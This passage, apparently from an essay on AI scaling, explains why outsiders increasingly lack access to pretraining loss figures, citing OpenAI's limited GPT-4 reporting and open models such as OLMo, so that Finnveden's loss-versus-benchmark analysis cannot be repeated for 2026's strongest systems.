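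Loss remains useful to developers, who can compare designs trained on the same data or check that a large run is going as planned, but outsiders have less and less access to it. OpenAI reported GPT-4's loss only as a point on a chart. It measured that loss on a private codebase and showed computing power only as a fraction of GPT-4's. It withheld the model's size and training data, citing competition and safety. Leading developers now rarely publish a pretraining loss for their best models, though the makers of open models such as OLMo release enough for others to measure it. Outsiders therefore can't repeat Finnveden's exercise with the strongest systems of 2026, because they have plenty of benchmark scores but no losses to plot them against.
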